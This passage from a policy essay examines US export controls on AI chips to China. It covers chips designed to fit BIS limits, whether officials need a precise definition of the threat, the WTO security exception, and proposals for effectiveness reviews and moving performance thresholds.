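A compromise on those chips is difficult because the qualities that would keep Chinese developers using them also add to China's abilities. If an American chip is no better than Huawei's, selling it adds little to those abilities but also gives developers little reason to stay. Patel argued that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they provide more compute. Huang said the chips were better because they were easier to program. If Huang is right, the United States could keep Chinese developers by selling them slower chips with good software. The orders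 for 3 million RTX cards suggest that this may work, although that many cards also provide a great deal of compute.

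## Whether the controls need a precise threat definition

BIS has usually specified exactly which chips it restricts while leaving the harm it fears vague. Critics want it to define the harm just as carefully, but many supporters think a tight definition would weaken the controls.

### Chips built to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data. Nvidia therefore cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its arithmetic speed the same, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar compromise. BIS later concluded that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* notes.

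Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did only about 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100. But it read its memory faster, and BIS's revised rule of October 2023 did not limit memory speed. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, points out that this made the H20 ideal for inference, which was becoming a larger part of AI work. With each chip for China, Nvidia reduced the performance that BIS counted but kept other performance that Chinese laboratories could use. In April 2025 the government sent letters to Nvidia, AMD and Intel requiring licences for chips it had previously allowed.

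A threat definition is harder to design around than a technical limit, because Nvidia could change the A800's links but not how much compute a laboratory needs to train a given model. BIS could call the A800 "nearly comparable" only because it wanted to limit training. Without some description of the harm, officials would have had no grounds to object to a chip that obeyed every published limit.

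Definitions can still be too narrow. According to Triolo, officials in 2022 were targeting chips for training the most advanced models, which helps explain why the next rule also allowed a chip suited to inference. Buyers can also exploit a definition if it becomes a legal test. If BIS refused chips only to companies building hacking models, applicants could describe their projects as coding assistants. Some of those descriptions would be true, but the models might still be able to hack, since Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in coding. A threat definition is therefore safer as a guide for the officials who set the limits than as a test that relies on customers' descriptions of their projects.

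### The case for defining the harm

The argument for precision has five premises, and each concerns something officials cannot do without a defined harm:

1. They cannot measure success, because they have not said what the control should prevent.
2. They cannot set a technical limit, because they do not know how much compute the harm requires.
3. They cannot keep the control from spreading to harmless goods.
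4. They cannot give allies a reason that allied laws recognise.
5. They cannot say when to stop.

Triolo, who advises companies on China, writes that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, and asks "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" Steinfeld takes the government's aims as given, but concedes that the link between slowing Chinese technology and making America safer "may be unclear". Without an agreed aim, people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. An official who wanted a lead would consider that a success, but one who wanted to keep a certain hacking ability out of China altogether would consider it a failure.

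A technical limit based on a harm doesn't need to match what manufacturers consider advanced. If a 14-nanometre chip is good enough to guide a missile, the limit should be 14 nanometres, however old the process. Triolo criticises BIS for treating logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced in 2022, when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. He objects that nobody in the industry still called the older processes advanced, and that officials never clearly defined the term. The better objection is that BIS never connected the limit to missiles or any other harm.

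Sullivan promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Triolo argues that the controls grew to cover whole supply chains. CSIS describes one way this happened. BIS had long restricted American support for foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 it decided that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" such support, so an American technician who serviced machines in a Chinese memory factory needed a licence under a rule about weapons. A definition that can be stretched this far lets officials regulate almost any activity in the industry.

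Allied governments have less legal freedom to act without a precise threat definition. Most can restrict an unlisted item because of its end use only if that use is military or involves weapons of mass destruction. European Union law also allows a member state to put items on its own list for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used that provision for its 2023 controls on chipmaking machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports with military uses, rules out controls aimed at any one state. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said of China that "no way are we going to let them catch up", but these governments could not write that aim into a regulation.

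Allies may not need a precise American threat definition to adopt controls. CSIS found that they generally have the legal authority to control chips and chipmaking equipment themselves, and that their willingness to act and capacity to enforce also matter. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023 after the United States had given several reasons at once. A clear American definition would have made their legal work easier, but it might not have changed their decisions.

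### Cap, slow or shape

More fundamentally, Tang and Tran cannot tell whether the United States wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its advance, or merely shape the conditions in which it develops. These aims lead to different decisions about the same shipment.

Suppose Nvidia applies to send 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company, about as many as ByteDance and Tencent each received in the summer of 2026. China's chip factories would take a little over three days to produce as much computing power at their forecast output for 2026.

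| Aim | What the official needs to know | Decision on 10,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | How much compute the buyer has, and where the ceiling is | Approve if the buyer would stay below the ceiling; refuse if the chips would take it over |
| Slow | How much time the chips would save China | Refuse, unless three days is too little to matter |
| Shape | What the buyer would use instead, and which conditions it would accept | Approve if the sale keeps the buyer on American software and under monitoring; refuse if it brings large orders for Chinese chips |

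A cap has to specify a number. If Washington wanted no Chinese company to have more than 50,000 such chips, it would approve the sale to a company with 20,000 and refuse it to one with 45,000, because the sale would put it over the limit. If a company already had 60,000, the cap would have failed, and refusing the sale would not fix that. The January 2026 rule has a looser cap, since BIS wants China's computing capabilities not to exceed America's. The United States has five to seven times China's level, so this shipment would leave China far below that cap.

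An official who wants to slow China needs a yearly limit on total shipments, because each sale can seem trivial on its own. A shipment of 10,000 chips equals about three days of Chinese production, so an official might reasonably approve it. A hundred such shipments would add up to a million chips, or almost eleven months of production, and the official could approve every one by the same reasoning. BIS has not published a yearly limit in those terms, and its 50 percent volume cap depends on how many chips Americans buy.

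An official who wants to shape Chinese development would care less about the number of chips than about the terms of the sale. Beijing's reported "70:30" condition on imports could reverse the official's decision, because the company might have to buy about 23,000 Chinese chips along with its 10,000 H200s, and much of the money for the Chinese chips would go to Huawei.

Licensing decisions do not reveal which aim the government has. On 19 November, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. An approval rate of about a quarter could result from a cap, an attempt to slow China without stopping it,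 or a judgement about which customers were worth keeping. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The approvals broke no rule, but they suggest that BIS and the Pentagon disagree about which Chinese companies are dangerous.

### The case against a definition

Supporters of broad controls have four main reasons to resist a precise definition. AI is general-purpose, so nobody can list its harmful uses in advance. Evidence of harm arrives after the chips have shipped. Published limits invite evasion. According to the marginal claim, every chip adds to the danger, so there is no threshold.

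Recent history supports the first reason. In 2022 BIS mentioned nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance. By 2026 its list included "algorithmic theft" and disinformation, and the model that most alarmed American officials in between was one that wrote software exploits. A definition fixed in 2022 might have missed all three. Defenders of precision can answer that a definition can name an ability, such as taking over a company network unaided, or an amount of compute in one laboratory, instead of listing uses. BIS also already distinguishes between uses by exempting recommender systems from the November 2026 rule. But a company can switch a cluster from recommending videos to training a general model, so the exemption depends on monitoring how the cluster is used.

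The argument about late evidence assumes that wrongly approving a sale is harder to correct than wrongly refusing one. If BIS wrongly refuses a sale this year, it can approve the sale next year, but it cannot recall a chip from Shanghai. A wrongly approved sale does matter less over time. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, so after four years a chip has about a quarter of the speed of a comparable new one. Refusals can also have lasting effects. Triolo blames the American controls for pushing Beijing to build a licensing system for rare earths, which it imposed on seven of those elements in April 2025, and he expects that system to constrain American policy for a decade. A threat definition requires officials to write down a forecast that later evidence could contradict, but they don't have to prove harm before they act.

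Evasion is a serious problem for published limits. Tang and Tran describe how a customer can split a job among many small rentals, each below the limit. If a sensitive job can run on about ten separate clusters, officials may have to set the limit at a tenth of the size that concerns them. That would lower the November 2026 limit on remote access from 760 H200s to about 76. The rule already adds together data centres that operate as one, but someone has to notice that they are linked. Cloud companies would need to compare payments, timing and identities across accounts, and these checks would mostly affect innocent researchers and start-ups.

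This is more a reason to keep some limits secret or adjustable than to leave the harm undefined. Officials could publish the harm in general terms and keep the exact quantities classified, but that secrecy would prevent allies, companies and voters from checking the full definition.

Supporters who accept the marginal claim can also argue that the buyer's identity is enough to define the threat. When BIS issued its November rule, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In an August letter reported by Semafor, three conservative groups similarly called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips they need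 to challenge American dominance. This standard is clear and easy to apply if the government refuses every sale. But a government that has approved 879,000 chips is weighing the danger of each sale against something else, and it cannot work out from the buyer's nationality how many chips to allow.

The White House had another reason to avoid fixed rules, which is that a president who can tighten or relax the controls at will has more to trade with Beijing. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chips. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, had shared a post claiming that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA", and added "Correct" (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). But if China does not know what would get a control lifted, it has little reason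 to offer anything in return, and American companies cannot plan for the outcome.

### What the law requires a government to explain

American courts are unlikely to require a definition of the threat. Steinfeld explains that judges defer to agencies on national security, and that BIS hears appeals against its own licence refusals. A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that BIS was "largely free to implement export control policy as it sees fit".

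International trade law requires more, at least on paper. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed not to ban most exports to one another, but Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has a security exception. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns traffic in arms or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment, or is taken during war "or other emergency in international relations".

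For decades, no WTO panel ruled on how far a government could decide for itself that the security exception applied. The first panel to do so heard Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail (Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019)). Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its actions once it had invoked the exception. The panel disagreed in its report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019).

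The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) reproduces the main steps of the reasoning:

- The words "which it considers" do not let a government decide whether an emergency exists. A panel judges that objectively. An emergency can be armed conflict, but also "heightened tension or crisis".
- The government chooses its own essential security interests, but in good faith. It may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security.
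- It must articulate those interests "sufficiently enough to demonstrate their veracity". The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific it has to be.
- The restrictions must be at least plausible as protection for those interests.

Russia met all these conditions and won, largely because its conflict with Ukraine made the interests at stake obvious. The panel therefore required little precision from a country in armed conflict, but more from one in a period of tension. Article XXI also protects secrets, so a government can name the interest without revealing its evidence.

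The United States and China are not at war, so by this reasoning the United States would have to be fairly specific about the reasons for its chip controls. Those BIS gave in October 2022, including nuclear weapons design and hypersonic missiles, might well be specific enough, and restricting supercomputer chips is a plausible response to them. "Leadership in artificial intelligence" would be much harder to defend as a reason. It is at least close to the relabelled trade interest the panel warned about, particularly when officials also speak of keeping foreign customers dependent on American products.

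China challenged the chip rules at the WTO on 12 December 2022, claiming that they break several agreements, including the general ban on export restrictions and the duty to treat all members alike. It accused Washington of over-generalising the idea of national security and overstretching its export controls (Kanth (2022), in *Trade*). The commerce ministry added that the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains" and called the case necessary to defend China's legitimate interests (Inquirer Business' *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022)). The charge of overreach is the Chinese government's best legal argument, because the October 2022 rule covers every buyer in China, whether or not it has any connection to weapons.

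The United States objected to the forum instead of explaining the threat in more detail. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR), replied that the controls "relate to national security, and the WTO is not the appropriate forum" (TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022)). In a letter to Taiwan, which had asked to join the talks, USTR repeated its position that the WTO cannot review national security questions. The case has gone no further than the opening consultations. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending and has no entry after February 2023. Even a Chinese victory might not settle the dispute, because Washington has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

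China's own export control law is no more exact. CSIS notes that the 2020 law lets officials require licences for unlisted goods that would endanger "national security or national interests", and leaves those terms largely undefined. So other governments have no legal forum where they can make either country define its threat. The United States will adopt a definition only if Congress or the president wants one.

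### What the effectiveness bill would measure

The nearest thing to such a demand in Congress is the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act*, which Greg Stanton, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced in April 2026. U.S. Congress' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department's intelligence office 360 days to report on every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. It would have to work with the head of BIS and the Director of National Intelligence. For each control, the report would cover:

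- its stated purpose when the government imposed it;
- its effect on China's military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities;
- its effect on China's ability to make or buy advanced chips, and on the revenue and market share of the Chinese chip industry;
- its effect on Chinese AI, including computing capacity and how much people use the models;
- the revenue American companies lost, and whether it went to allied or Chinese competitors;
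- whether comparable foreign products had undermined the control, and whether they came from China or from allies;
- whether the control had achieved, and was still achieving, its stated security objective.

The office would also have to identify any controls that had hurt American industry without constraining China. The main report would be public, with a classified annex if needed. Stanton argued that China's push for self-reliance had accelerated since 2022, so Congress needed to know whether the controls were working (Office of Rep. Greg Stanton's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*).

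Several of these measurements would help settle disputes about the controls. Figures on where lost American revenue went would test Huang's argument about the market, and figures on Chinese computing capacity would test Sullivan's argument about the lead. Assigning the measurements to the State Department also means BIS wouldn't evaluate its own work, although the companies that lose sales would supply some of the evidence.

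The bill does not require anyone to define a threat. The office would compare each control with the purpose officials stated at the time, so a vague purpose would produce a vague comparison. Perhaps the report would embarrass the government into clearer statements, since the first column of the inventory would show which controls never had a testable purpose. However, the bill's preamble already declares that the controls "have impacted" China's military modernisation, which is one of the things the study is supposed to find out.

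Congress is closer to tightening the controls than to ordering a study of whether they work. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the study bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (*4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026)). AIP's bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), lists that vote as the latest action. In June Stanton offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). In December the House added the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which all concern export controls, to its final version of the annual defence bill (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

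### Indicators, reviews and moving limits

Officials can also choose something between a complete threat definition and none. They could name a few indicators in advance and say how each would change the policy. BIS could announce, for example, that it will tighten the controls if Chinese models come within three months of American ones on a fixed set of unpublished tests, and consider easing them if the gap exceeds a year. Such an indicator can show that a policy is failing without specifying a particular harm. BIS would have to fix the method for measuring the gap beforehand, because estimates for a single DeepSeek model ranged from two months to eight. An indicator can also stop tracking the danger it stands for, as general test scores would if a Chinese company trained a model mainly for hacking.

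Regular reviews are easier to legislate. The text of the MATCH Act (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) requires officials to identify the most important chipmaking equipment within 90 days and again every year for five years. It does not apply to AI chips, but Congress could use the same schedule for them. A review does little good without a standard, which was GAO's complaint about supercomputers. A fixed period can at least force a decision. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, after which somebody would have to argue for continuing or ending the block.

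Triolo recommends adjusting the limits as the technology advances, with help from a permanent group of technical advisers. A fixed limit becomes more restrictive in effect as chips improve, even if nobody changes the rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* illustrates this with the January 2025 rule, which would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100 equivalents each through 2027. That allowance equals about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s that followed. A country at the cap could do as much computing as before, but it would fall steadily further behind countries without a cap.

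A moving limit could be a fixed fraction of the speed of the best chip on sale. If that speed doubles every 1.9 years, a limit set at a fraction *f* keeps buyers without a licence

1.9 × log₂(1/*f*) years

behind. A limit of one half gives a lag of 1.9 years, and a limit of one quarter gives 3.8. This would put a number on the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead.

The main licensing threshold, a TPP of 4,800, has not moved since October 2022. If BIS had raised it at the same rate, it would have reached about 15,800 by January 2026, which is also the TPP of the H200. The H200 would then have been close to qualifying for licence-free sale at about the time BIS began to consider applications for it. The limit BIS chose for case-by-case review, 21,000, is higher than 15,800. Either number would need to be paired with a limit on quantity, because buyers can make up for slower chips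 by buying more.

Moving limits also suit only some threats. If officials want to preserve a lead, the limit can rise as American chips improve, because the gap stays the same. If they fear something that takes a fixed amount of compute, such as a particular weapons simulation, a rising limit will eventually allow the export of the hardware it needs. In that case, they should keep the limit fixed until China can get that much compute elsewhere. BIS would therefore have to decide which kind of harm it fears before choosing a fixed or moving limit.
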